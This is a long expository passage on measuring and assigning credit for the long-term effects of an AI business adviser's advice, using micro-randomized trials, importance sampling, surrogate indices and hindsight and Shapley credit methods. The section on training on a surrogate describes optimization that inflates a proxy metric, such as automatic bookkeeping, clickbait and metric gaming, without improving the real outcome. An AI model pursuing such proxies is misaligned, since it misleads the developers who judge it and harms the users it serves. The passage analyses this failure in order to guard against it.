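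Y is the final outcome, and E is the average over all users. An excursion is a departure from the policy at one point only. Before and after that point, the system chooses as it normally would, and it responds to whatever the forced action changed. Suppose t is the moment in March when the adviser considers a discount on the coats. Then τ(t) is the difference in survival between giving every shop the discount advice at that moment and giving it to none. As with the policy gradient, this includes the effect of any loans the adviser suggests later.

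The logs are enough to estimate this difference. Qian proves that

τ(t) = E[ p¹(A | H) / p(A | H) × Y − p⁰(A | H) / p(A | H) × Y ]

A is 1 if the system took the action and 0 if it didn't, and H is everything recorded up to that point. p(A | H) is the probability of the choice the system actually made. p¹(A | H) and p⁰(A | H) are the probabilities of that same choice when the action is forced on and when it is forced off, so each is either 1 or 0. The formula divides each shop's outcome by the probability of the choice it received. A shop that had a one-in-five chance of getting the advice and got it counts five times, because it represents itself and four similar shops that didn't get it.

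In an example with 1,000 shops, half are struggling and half are healthy. The adviser recommends the discount to struggling shops with probability 0.8 and to healthy shops with probability 0.2. The advice raises survival by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| | Shops | Survivors | Survivors divided by probability of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling, told to discount | 400 | 260 | 260 / 0.8 = 325 |
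| Healthy, told to discount | 100 | 95 | 95 / 0.2 = 475 |
| Struggling, not told | 100 | 60 | 60 / 0.2 = 300 |
| Healthy, not told | 400 | 360 | 360 / 0.8 = 450 |

In a simple comparison, the advice to discount looks very harmful, since 71% of the shops that received it survive (355 of 500), against 84% of the others (420 of 500). After weighting, 800 of 1,000 shops survive with the advice and 750 of 1,000 without it, which correctly shows that the advice raises survival by 5 percentage points. The g-formula could have given the same answer, but only with a record of everything that influenced the advice, whereas weighting requires only the outcome and the probability of each choice.

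The formula weights only one decision out of 200, because the definition leaves the other 199 to the policy in force. Older methods for treatments that change over time estimate the effects of fixed sequences of actions, or of an action followed by no further treatment. Qian argues that with hundreds of decisions, these methods need either more parameters than a trial can estimate or implausible assumptions.

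The method assumes that the system has a real chance of choosing either option whenever the choice is open (positivity), and that, given the record, its choice is unrelated to how the shop would fare under each option (sequential ignorability). The randomization guarantees both. Qian also assumes that advice to one shop doesn't affect other shops' outcomes. Randomization can't guarantee this, and it is false for competing grocers.

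Sometimes a user shouldn't be sent an action, such as a phone notification while driving. Neither forced rule does anything at such moments, so they add zero to the average effect. Qian's effect also includes any change in later opportunities. If an owner finds the discount advice irritating and mutes the app for a month, τ(t) includes the effect of missing good advice during that month.

Qian subtracts a prediction of each person's outcome before weighting, to make the estimate more precise. The prediction can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate in large samples, because the weights use the known randomization probabilities. Qian tested this in simulated trials of 30 decision points, using deliberately wrong prediction models. The estimates showed almost no bias even with 30 people, while two standard methods for repeated measurements were substantially biased.

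The result is an average over many shops, so it measures the effect of a kind of advice, but it doesn't show whether the March advice caused one particular shop to close.

### One prompt and a week of walking

Qian applied the method to HeartSteps, a trial that encouraged inactive adults to walk more. It followed 37 people for six weeks, with five decision points a day, or 210 per person. People were eligible for a suggestion about 80% of the time. They were ineligible if they were driving, already walking, or had no stable phone connection. At each eligible decision point, the system had a 0.6 probability of sending a suggestion to walk or stretch. Qian estimated how the suggestions from the first five weeks affected the final outcome, each person's average daily step count in week six.

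On average, one prompt raised the count by 69 steps a day, with a 95% interval from −107 to 245. When Qian let the effect change steadily over time, the estimate for the first prompt was 344 steps (−74 to 761), and it fell by 3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose during the first week and reached zero around the end of the second. Qian suggests that early prompts may help people build a habit, while later ones reach people who already have the habit or are tired of the messages.

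All of these intervals include zero, so this is a hypothesis for a larger trial to test. The estimate is also implausibly large. There were 175 decision points in the first five weeks. If each prompt added 69 steps a day and the effects added up, a person prompted at every eligible moment would walk about 12,000 more steps a day than a person who got no prompts, so much of the 69 must be noise. An effect of 5 steps per prompt would be more plausible, but a trial would need roughly 94,000 people to detect it.

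HeartSteps shows that the method can run on real data with a delayed outcome and hundreds of actions per person. The method can also detect that early actions matter most, a result that a rule giving most credit to recent actions would exclude from the start.

### The randomness already in a language model's logs

An AI adviser built on a language model may not need added randomization. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. Two shops that send identical messages may therefore get different advice by chance. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives the probability of a whole response as the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the developer can calculate how likely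 each shop's advice was.

Qian's formula uses the probability p that the adviser recommends a discount, but the model supplies the probability of one exact wording, and there are thousands of ways to recommend a discount. The developer can estimate p by sampling 100 new replies from the saved conversation and counting how many recommend the discount. If 30 do, p is about 0.3. Each sample has to start before any written reasoning, because that reasoning often already determines the recommendation.

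The adviser's choice also has to be random in practice. Many systems draw only from the few most likely tokens, and some always take the most likely one, which leaves no alternative advice to compare. If the adviser recommends a discount to only one in 1,000 shops in a given situation, that shop gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the result. If owners can ask for several replies and keep the one they like, their judgment affects which advice the shop follows, which reintroduces confounding.

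Developers need to save the probabilities at the time of the draw, because recomputing them later with different software may give the wrong weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the software that runs a model for users with the software that trains it. The two can give the same token different probabilities, even with the same parameters, because they round and add numbers differently. The gap is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks they use.

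### Why reweighting whole runs fails

Logged probabilities suggest a more ambitious shortcut. Suppose a developer has a year of logs from the old adviser and wants to know how many shops would have survived with a new one. In principle there is no need to deploy the new adviser at all. The developer can give each logged shop the weight

w = (new probability of choice 1 / old probability of choice 1) × … × (new probability of choice 200 / old probability of choice 200)

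and take the weighted average of the outcomes. Shops that happened to get the advice the new adviser would have favored count for more. This technique is called importance sampling, and its estimate is correct on average as long as the old adviser could have made every choice that the new one might make.

The problem is that the weights multiply. Their second moment, the average of their squares, measures how unequal they are, and a value of 1 means they are all equal. As a rule of thumb, n weighted shops give about as much information as n/m unweighted shops, where m is the second moment.

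Suppose the old adviser chose between two options with even odds, and the new one chooses the same options with odds of about 66 to 34. The second moment for one choice is then 0.66² / 0.5 + 0.34² / 0.5, or about 1.1, so the logs lose only about a tenth of their value. For 100 independent choices, the second moment is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a million logged shops give about as much information as 70 shops using the new adviser. For 200 choices, the second moment is about 190 million, and a million logged shops give less information than one shop using the new adviser.

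The typical weight after 100 choices is only about 0.005, although the weights average 1. Nearly every shop contributes almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on a few rare runs with enormous weights that may not be in the logs at all. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps, even though the weight of a typical run shrinks toward zero.

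They also examine two ways to make the weights smaller. The first multiplies each reward only by the weights of the decisions that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but a shop's survival is observed after all 200 decisions, so it is still multiplied by all 200 weights. The second method weights each situation by how often the new policy would reach it compared with the old one. The variance then grows only with the square of the number of steps, provided that the analyst knows these ratios and they stay within fixed limits. This could work if a few numbers, such as cash and stock, captured everything that matters for a shop's future. If the situation has to include the whole conversation with the owner, the ratio is again the full product of the decision weights.

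Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested importance sampling on language-model agents that answered questions, shopped on a mock website and did simulated household and science tasks. The weights for whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. In most of their tests, the method ranked five versions of an agent that differed in how often they acted at random. It tended to rank them backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 is a perfectly reversed one.

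Their own method, which uses the logs to train a simulator of the agent's surroundings and then runs the new agent inside it, averaged +0.82. That is promising, but they tested only five versions, and some of the intervals are very wide. Simulating a shopping website is also much easier than simulating a town's economy over a year, and a simulator's errors can build up from step to step.

Developers who train language models face the same explosion in weights on a smaller scale, because the model that produced the logs is usually slightly older than the one in training. Han and Hu describe the usual compromise, which weights each token by its own ratio and leaves out the product. This estimates a different quantity, namely how the result would change if the new model made its choices in the situations that the old model had reached. Each step is in effect a small departure from the old policy,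 as in Qian's method. The estimate is reliable only while the new model stays close to the old one. Even then, a few tokens can get huge weights, so many developers cap the weights and accept some bias.

The practical advice is therefore to change the adviser a little, deploy it, collect new logs and repeat. This works well when results arrive in minutes, but each round takes a year if the result is whether a shop survives the year.

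### Good advice withheld, risky advice given

Critics object that a trial deliberately withholds help. If the Scottish trial's estimate is right, roughly 110 fewer men in the placebo group would have died by 2011 had they received the drug. Defenders usually reply that nobody knew this when the trial began. McKenzie and Puerto likewise note that many earlier evaluations of business training had difficulty detecting any benefit, so the Kenyan women who missed the course missed something of unknown value.

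This reply is convincing at the start of a trial but gets weaker as evidence comes in. In an ordinary trial, researchers can stop early and give everyone the better treatment. When the outcome comes late, they may not learn which version was better until the holdout has suffered all the harm. A shop that has closed, for example, can't benefit from a better adviser. A developer can reduce the harm by giving the holdout the existing version instead of nothing, and by ending the trial if early signs are very bad.

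Randomizing single actions is sometimes too dangerous. No responsible developer would choose at random whether to advise an owner to borrow against the family home. Micro-randomized trials therefore randomize only at moments when every option is acceptable. Qian's formula stays valid under this rule, but the trial yields no evidence about the excluded moments. This limitation is serious because the few decisions that can ruin a shop are also the ones with effects large enough to detect. The developer can still vary less dangerous parts of the advice, such as whether the adviser suggests borrowing £5,000 or £8,000 when it judges both to be safe.

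The ethical objection is weaker when the adviser is already undecided. A language model that draws its replies at random already gives different advice to similar shops, so saving the probabilities exposes the owners to no additional risk. The owners should have a say in whether the developer raises the probability of advice it believes to be worse, because that would expose them to more risk.

Another objection is that the estimated excursion effect depends on the policy around it, as Qian shows with a model of user fatigue. Suppose each prompt adds 50 steps, but each pair of consecutive prompts reduces the total by 30. If the system sends prompts with probability p, a prompt in the middle of the trial has an average effect of 50 − 60p steps. The effect is +38 at p = 0.2, +14 at p = 0.6, and −4 at p = 0.9. Two careful trials of the same prompt could therefore correctly estimate effects of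 opposite sign if they sent prompts at different rates.

Qian and colleagues regard this dependence as useful, because a developer who wants to improve a system needs to know how a change would affect it as it now runs. A result of −4 at p = 0.9 correctly implies that the system should send fewer prompts, but not that it should send none, since the first few prompts would help. Credit measured this way is a guide to the next small change, and the developer has to measure it again after a large one.

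## The view that early measures can stand in for late outcomes

Measuring an adviser's effect again after every large change is impractical if each measurement takes a year. Some researchers would therefore end the trial after a month and predict the later effect from an early measure, called a surrogate. Cancer researchers, for example, often judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumors, because learning whether it prolongs lives would take years.

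An early measure must do more than correlate with the late outcome to stand in for it. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that, among patients with the same early measure, those who got the treatment and those who didn't must also fare equally well in the end. If a drug shrinks tumors but also damages the heart, patients on the drug will die more often than untreated patients with equally small tumors, so tumor size doesn't meet this criterion.

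### Predicting a year from a month

A single measure rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome. They need two sets of records. The past records contain early measures and late outcomes, but they don't have to show who received the treatment. The records of a short experiment show who received the treatment and the early measures that followed, but not the late outcome. The procedure has three steps:

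1. In the past records, estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures S and starting characteristics X. This prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the surrogate index.
2. Use the index to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

Suppose that in past records, shops that keep accounts at day 30 survive the year 80% of the time, and other shops 60% of the time. A developer gives the AI adviser to a random half of a new group of shops. After 30 days, 55% of the shops with the AI keep accounts, compared with 40% of those without it. The predicted survival rate is 0.55 × 80% + 0.45 × 60% = 71% with the AI and 0.40 × 80% + 0.60 × 60% = 68% without it, so the predicted gain is 3 percentage points.

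The method reduces the number of shops a trial needs as well as the time it takes. The sample-size formula used earlier gives about 7,400 shops to detect a 3-point change in survival, but only about 350 to detect a 15-point change in account-keeping. Fewer shops are needed because the method ignores variation in survival that has nothing to do with accounts, such as roadworks and knee operations. Credit is also easier to divide, because by day 30 the AI has given about 16 pieces of advice instead of 200. But the figure of 350 assumes that the 20-point survival gap between shops that keep accounts and shops that don't is known and is caused by account-keeping.

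### What the prediction takes for granted

The predicted gain equals the true average effect if three assumptions hold. T is 1 for shops with the AI and 0 for the rest, and G shows whether a shop belongs to the experiment or to the past records. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

- Unconfounded treatment: T ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X within the experiment. Among shops with the same starting characteristics, those that get the AI are no healthier or weaker than the rest. A coin toss guarantees this.
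- Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion: T ⊥ Y | S, X within the experiment. Among shops with the same early measures and starting characteristics, those with the AI survive as often as those without it. No effect of the AI may bypass the early measures.
- Comparability: G ⊥ Y | S, X. The link between early measures and survival is the same in the experiment as in the past records.

Each kind of shop in the experiment must also appear in the past records. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions have no testable implications in these data, since no record contains both the treatment and the late outcome. A developer can check them only by waiting for the late outcomes of at least some experiments.

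Athey and colleagues tested whether early measures could predict late outcomes, using a randomized trial of a job-assistance program for welfare recipients in California in the 1980s. Researchers followed everyone in the trial for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late outcomes of the 5,445 people there and estimated the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places. Their index predicted a gain of 6.1 points in Riverside from the first year and a half of data on jobs, earnings and welfare payments. The early effect faded, so assuming that it would last would have given too high an estimate, 11.7 points.

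This is a good result, but the task was easier than predicting a shop's survival. The nine-year average includes the first year and a half, which contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict only the rest. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (Lal, Imbens and Hull, 2026) tried to predict employment in the ninth year alone, and its estimates were closer to the truth with eight years of early data than with four.

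The Riverside prediction also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) points out that an index that works in one trial may fail in another. Athey and colleagues therefore hope that researchers will build a public library of indices that have matched late results in many programs.

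### From a gain of 3 points to a loss of half a point

Suppose half of the 20-point gap in survival between shops with and without accounts reflects the owner's diligence. Diligent owners keep accounts, but they also open on time and pay their suppliers. Persuading an owner to keep accounts then raises the shop's chance of survival by 10 points instead of 20, and the AI's true effect is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points.

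| Per 100 shops | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep accounts unprompted | 40 shops, 80% survive | 40 shops, 80% survive |
| Keep accounts because of the AI | none | 15 shops, 70% survive |
| Keep no accounts | 60 shops, 60% survive | 45 shops, 60% survive |
| All | 68% survive | 69.5% survive |

In this example the AI affects survival only through account-keeping, yet surrogacy fails. Among shops that keep accounts, 80% survive without the AI and only about 77% with it, because the AI has added less diligent owners to the group. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives the same argument in algebra. Let T be the treatment, U a hidden cause unrelated to it, S = T + U the surrogate, and Y = S + U the outcome. The treatment affects Y only through S. But U = S − T, so Y = 2S − T, which still depends on the treatment when S is fixed.

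Suppose the AI also encourages owners to borrow, and the extra debt lowers survival by 2 points. The debt doesn't affect whether a shop keeps accounts at day 30, so the index still predicts a gain of 3 points. The true effect is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 points, which means one extra shop in every 200 closes because of the AI.

This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the early measure, and a better early measure goes with a better late outcome, yet the treatment makes the late outcome worse. It can happen even if the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measure. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes a streaming service that gets loyal subscribers to watch much more while slightly putting off those who are close to canceling. Total viewing rises and so do cancelations.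 Similarly, out of every 100 shops, the AI might persuade 20 robust ones to start keeping accounts, though they would have survived without them, and irritate 5 fragile ones into giving theirs up. Account-keeping would rise by the same 15 points, but more shops would close.

A developer who suspects that borrowing matters can add each shop's debt at day 30 to the index. Athey and colleagues recommend using several measures because each one covers another route from treatment to outcome. However, no measure taken at day 30 can capture the effects of the advice the AI gives over the next eleven months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, lists this as an open problem. A permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the early measurement, which violates surrogacy.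 The index is therefore better suited to advice given only in the first month than to advice that continues all year.

### Errors that the statistics don't reveal

An index can be wrong and still have a narrow confidence interval, because the interval reflects only the variation in the early measures, not the possibility that the assumptions are false. Chen demonstrated this with a marketing experiment in which a retailer had emailed some of 64,000 customers. Chen hid some of the purchases at random and used website visits to predict them. The index was off by about 25%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A statistical test that compared the index with an estimate corrected using the purchases that weren't hidden detected the problem in only 11% of the random splits. The test did detect the problem in another experiment, which had 14 million users.

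The corrected estimate is itself a useful alternative when some late outcomes have already arrived. The method, prediction-powered inference, computes

effect among units with known outcomes + λ × (predicted effect among all units − predicted effect among units with known outcomes)

where λ determines how much weight the predictions get. If the units with known outcomes are a random sample, the two predicted effects are equal on average. Bad predictions therefore add noise but no bias. Chen recommends this as the main analysis and would use the surrogate index only to see how much the answer depends on assumptions.

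If shops join a trial at a steady rate, then 15 months after the first one joins, a fifth of those enrolled will have a full year's outcome. The developer could then predict the outcomes for the rest. But the first shops to join may have keener owners or have opened in a better year. The method fails if the AI's effect on them differs from its effect on shops that joined later.

### Learning the link from past experiments

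The 20-point gap misleads because owners chose for themselves whether to keep accounts. A developer that has already run many year-long experiments can avoid this problem. Suppose one past experiment raised account-keeping by 5 points and survival by 0.5, and another raised them by 20 points and 2. The experiments assigned shops at random, so owners' diligence can't explain why survival rose by a tenth as much as account-keeping in both. Keeping accounts therefore adds 10 points to a shop's chance of survival. Multiplying this by the new AI's 15-point effect on account-keeping gives the correct effect on survival, 1.5 points. Statisticians call the past experiments instruments, which are sources of variation in the early measure that are unrelated to the hidden causes.

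Small experiments reintroduce the earlier error. With 1,200 shops in each group, the groups' rates of account-keeping typically differ by about 2 points by chance, because one group happens to get more diligent owners. Shops in that group also survive more often, by the earlier ratio of 20 points. If the past experiments' real effects on account-keeping were also about 2 points, the fitted slope would be halfway between 10 and 20, and adding more experiments of the same size wouldn't correct it.

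Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the shops in each experiment at random into two halves. In a simple version with one early measure, the slope is

Σ (S₁ × Y₂) / Σ (S₁ × S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the changes in account-keeping in the first and second half, Y₂ is the change in survival in the second half, and the sums run over all past experiments. A chance surplus of diligent owners in one half has no connection with the other half, so these errors cancel over many experiments.

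The method still assumes that the new AI affects survival only through the early measures, or through something they track closely. If no past experiment changed borrowing, the slope contains no information about the harm from loans. The method also needs restrictions on how the hidden cause works. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives an example in which the effects of the hidden cause and the early measure are separate and add together. Here, that would mean that keeping accounts helps careless owners as much as diligent ones.

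Most developers will find the number of experiments required a bigger obstacle. Sigerson and colleagues note that this approach needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and that few platforms have that many. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) finds a similar limit for a method that uses the overall results of past experiments instead of individual records. That method relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions, but predicting survival from 30 daily results would take at least 30 year-long experiments, and usually many more. The experts at the workshop still preferred links learned from experiments wherever enough experiments exist.

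### Using traces of the hidden cause

A developer with no past experiments may still have indirect evidence, or proxies, of diligence. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses two. For the shops, the first proxy, W, might be whether the owner filed last year's tax return on time, and the second, Z, how promptly the owner answered a survey. Ordinary adjustment for W corrects too little, because filing on time is a crude measure of diligence, but Z can be used to estimate the shortfall. If W and Z are related only through diligence, comparing how tax filing and survival each vary with Z shows how strongly diligence affects survival.

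Formally, the analyst looks in the past records for a function h that satisfies

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

and then uses h in place of the surrogate index to predict outcomes in the experiment.

Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. They split the data from a randomized trial in two, hid the late outcome in one part and the treatment in the other, and used earnings and employment in years two and three to predict earnings in year four. The trial showed a gain of $15.30 a week. The standard index gave an estimate of $7.05, adding the two proxies as ordinary variables gave $7.30, and the new method gave $16.43.

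That estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so it doesn't rule out the standard index's estimate. Hung and Chen's choice of proxies is also open to question. They used a high-school equivalency certificate as W and being a native English speaker as Z. The method requires Z to be unrelated to late earnings once ability and earlier earnings are held fixed, but native speakers might well win promotions that others don't. The method also assumes that both proxies carry enough information about the hidden cause, that the link between early and late outcomes is otherwise stable, and that no effect bypasses the early measures. It would therefore correct the shop estimate from 3 points to 1.5, but not to −0.5.

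### Averaging many noisy measures

Lal and colleagues address a different fault. Perhaps the AI affects survival through a shop's underlying financial health, which nobody observes, and account-keeping, the bank balance and late payments are all noisy signs of it. An index built on one noisy sign underestimates the AI's effect. With k equally noisy signs whose errors are unrelated, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

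k / (k + r)

where r is the variance of each sign's error divided by the variance of the underlying state. If r is 4, one sign recovers 20% of the effect, four recover half and 36 recover 90%.

With so many overlapping measures, ordinary regression tends to give large weights to accidental patterns. Lal and colleagues use ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights toward zero. This makes the underestimate slightly worse but the result much more stable. In their simulations, when the underlying state had several dimensions, ridge regression clearly beat the common practice of keeping only the ten strongest predictors. But with six signs for each dimension, even ridge regression stayed biased as the number of dimensions grew, and a shop's health may well have many dimensions.

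The theory assumes that the AI works only through the hidden state, that all the links are linear, and that the errors in the signs are unrelated to survival. Diligence would violate the last assumption if it made the books look tidier and also helped the shop in ways unrelated to its finances. All the signs would then share the same error, and averaging them would not remove it.

### What happens when a system trains on the surrogate

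So far the developer has used the index to judge a finished adviser. The developer could also train on it, since a reward after 30 days allows twelve rounds of learning a year instead of one. In the policy gradient, the developer would replace each shop's survival with its predicted survival, 0.8 for a shop with accounts and 0.6 for one without. The training would then reinforce any advice that leads to accounts, whether or not the advice helps the shop.

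Suppose the adviser tries two approaches. It coaches some owners in bookkeeping, which raises account-keeping from 40% to 55% and survival by 1.5 points. For others it fills in the books itself from bank records, which raises account-keeping to 100% but does not change survival, because no owner reads the books. The index predicts a survival gain of 3 points from coaching and 12 from automatic books, so training favors automatic books. Once the adviser has adopted them everywhere, the index predicts that 80% of shops will survive, but the true rate is still 68%. Account-keeping predicted survival in past records partly because it took diligence and made owners look at their finances. Automatic books require neither, so the past relationship no longer holds.

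Athey and colleagues note that clicks on ads predict purchases when the ads are informative, but not when the advertiser switches to clickbait, and they compare this with schools that teach to the test. Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry about "metric gaming". If people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, a team can send everyone a notification on day 7 and raise the first number without affecting the second. In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The experts thought such reversals were rare among ordinary product changes, but training selects for whatever raises the early measure most.

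Choosing the advice with the highest predicted benefit favors advice that the index overrates, even without any trickery. If the index's errors vary as much across kinds of advice as the true effects do, and both are normally distributed, then on average only half of the winning advice's predicted advantage is real. A developer who compares two versions of the adviser will usually see a small predicted advantage, so overestimating it does little harm. Training compares many small variations and repeatedly moves toward the ones that score best, so it accumulates both the real improvements and the errors.

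Using several measures makes the index harder to inflate. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks but doesn't keep people on the website. The developer can also keep some measures out of the reward and use them only to check the trained system, though these will miss any harm they don't track. Neither precaution shows whether the index is still linked to survival. To find out, the developer has to follow a randomly chosen group of shops to the end of the year, with a holdout for comparison, and repeat this when training has changed the adviser substantially. Detecting a true 3-point gain this way takes the same 7,400 shops and twelve months that the index was meant to avoid, but one trial can check an index that the developer has used for many smaller decisions.

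## The view that credit can be computed from recorded runs

A developer who follows shops to the end of the year has a final result for each shop, plus logs of every piece of advice, the owner's replies, the weekly takings and the bank balance. Standard training ignores most of this and uses only the final result. Some researchers think they can calculate from these logs which actions mattered, so that the adviser learns more from the same number of shops.

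### Forecasting the result along the way

The most common approach is to learn a value estimate, a forecast of the final result from each situation. Suppose the forecast chance of survival is 80% before the owner discounts the coats and 77% afterwards. The advice then gets a credit of −3 percentage points instead of the blame for the whole closure. Reward redistribution applies the same idea to the reward itself. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a model to predict the final result from the record so far, then assigns each change in the prediction as a reward to the step where it occurs.

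Both methods learn their forecasts from the same noisy closures. A forecast can also drop for reasons unrelated to the advice. If the council digs up the road on the day the owner discounts the coats, the methods attribute the drop caused by the roadworks to the advice for that shop. Many training methods also use a discount factor, which gives more credit to actions closer to the result. With a factor of 0.95 per step, an action 100 steps before the result gets 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the final action's credit, regardless of how much it mattered.

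### What the outcome reveals about the action

Hindsight credit works backwards from the outcome. It compares how likely the action was, given the outcome, with how likely it was beforehand. If surviving shops got the discount advice less often than the adviser usually gives it, the advice probably did harm. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, built this comparison into a method called counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA). The credit of action a, taken in situation s, for outcome u is

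w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and p(a | s, u) is the probability that it chose a in s, given that u came later. A credit of zero means that the action made the outcome just as likely as the policy's usual mix of actions would.

Suppose 1,000 shops have unsold coats in March, and the adviser recommends a discount with probability 0.3.

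| | Survived | Closed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount advice | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Hold advice | 590 | 110 | 700 |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The discount advice went to 210 of the 800 surviving shops (26.25%), so its credit for survival is 0.2625 / 0.3 − 1 = −0.125. By Bayes' rule, this equals the survival rate with the advice (70%) divided by the overall survival rate (80%), minus 1. The advice went to 45% of the shops that closed, so its credit for closure is 0.45 / 0.3 − 1 = +0.5, which means the advice made closure 50% more likely than the adviser's usual mix of advice did.

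COCOA updates the policy for every option, including the advice the shop didn't get. In the earlier example with the single number θ, each surviving shop pushes θ by 0.21 × (−0.125) for discounting and by −0.21 × 0.054 for holding, for a total of −0.0375. A closed shop has a reward of 0 and gives no push. The average push is 0.8 × (−0.0375) = −0.03, the same as with the ordinary policy gradient. But the ordinary policy gradient's individual pushes range from −0.56 to +0.24, so COCOA removes nearly all of the noise.

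But this calculation needs the ratio, which here comes from the same 1,000 results, so it provides no more information about the coats than comparing survival rates does. If the adviser gives a routine piece of advice half the time, and the advice changes survival by 0.02 percentage points, the share of surviving shops that received it would be 50.006% instead of 50%. Detecting that difference takes as many shops as the skeptics calculated. COCOA can do better only if the neural network it uses to model the ratio applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones.

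The method helps most when a run produces many separate rewards. Meulemans and colleagues tested it on a game in which the player can pick up a key in the first step, then collects apples with varying rewards, and can use the key 100 steps later to open a door to a treasure. The ordinary rule credits picking up the key with every later reward, including the apples. COCOA learns that the key has no influence on the apples and gives it zero credit for them. It needed fewer runs than the other methods, and its results stayed fairly stable as the distance between key and door grew, while the other methods' results got worse. A shop's closure is a single outcome, so the method has much less to separate.

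The choice of outcome also matters. An earlier version of hindsight credit, from 2019, used the whole later situation as the outcome instead of the reward. A shop's December books record that it discounted its coats in March, so the advice can be inferred from them with certainty. The ratio is then 1 / 0.3 for every shop that got the advice, whether or not the advice mattered. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in this case the method is no better than the ordinary policy gradient.

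Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, found a weakness in COCOA. It applies the ratio only to rewards that come after the action's own step, and handles the reward in that step the way the ordinary rule does. They built a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. The last step gives a reward of +0.02 or −0.02 depending on that action, and every earlier step gives −0.08 or +0.12 at random. Even with perfect ratios, COCOA learned much more slowly than a corrected version that also applies the ratio to immediate rewards.

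The corrected version isn't always the best choice either. In a second game, the player moves a paddle to catch a fruit falling through a 40-row grid, and the paddle may freeze early. The correction helped most when the paddle froze after four steps and the intermediate rewards were very noisy. With little noise, ordinary learned value estimates did better at almost every setting. They also did much better on a 200-step moon-landing task, where useful feedback comes soon after each action. The weakness would hardly affect a developer who rewards only survival, because all earlier rewards would be zero, but it would affect one who also rewards weekly takings.

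### Dividing credit between actions that work together

Suppose a shop closes because it discounted its coats in March and also took out a loan in July, and either alone would have been harmless. Undoing either one would have saved the shop, so a method that tests one action at a time assigns 100% of the blame to each, for a total of 200%.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this double counting. It undoes the actions one after another, credits each with the change that occurs at its turn, and averages over all possible orders. If the discount goes first, undoing it saves the shop, and undoing the loan then adds nothing. In the other order the loan gets all the blame, so on average each gets half. For T actions, the credit of action t is

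φ(t) = Σ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! × [f(Z with t) − f(Z)]

where the sum runs over all sets Z of other actions, |Z| is the number of actions in Z, and f(Z) is the recorded result minus the expected result with the actions in Z replaced. In this example the discount and the loan each get −0.5.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use these values to train a system. A run of 200 actions has about 10⁶⁰ possible sets of actions, so they sample a few. For each sampled set, they simulate the run again with replacement actions and reuse the recorded random outcomes wherever the simulated run matches the real one. This cancels much of the noise the two runs share when they are compared.

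Li and colleagues' main test is a 100-step task that separates skill from luck. The first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Their Shapley method correctly gives the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch. It learned faster than the alternatives when rewards were noisy, but several alternatives matched or beat it when they weren't. In another task, which requires 5 to 25 correct actions in a row, every alternative failed by 15 steps. The Shapley method worked on longer versions but did worse on the longest. Li and colleagues had given every method one successful run to start from.

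A 13-step task shows how much the credit depends on the replacement actions. The player has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Nearly every step gets similar credit if the replacement actions are random, but the steps after the door get almost none if the replacements come from a player who already knows how to walk to the goal. An adviser's credit would likewise depend on whether the developer replaces its advice with random advice, an older version's advice or no advice.

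### Restarting a run from the middle

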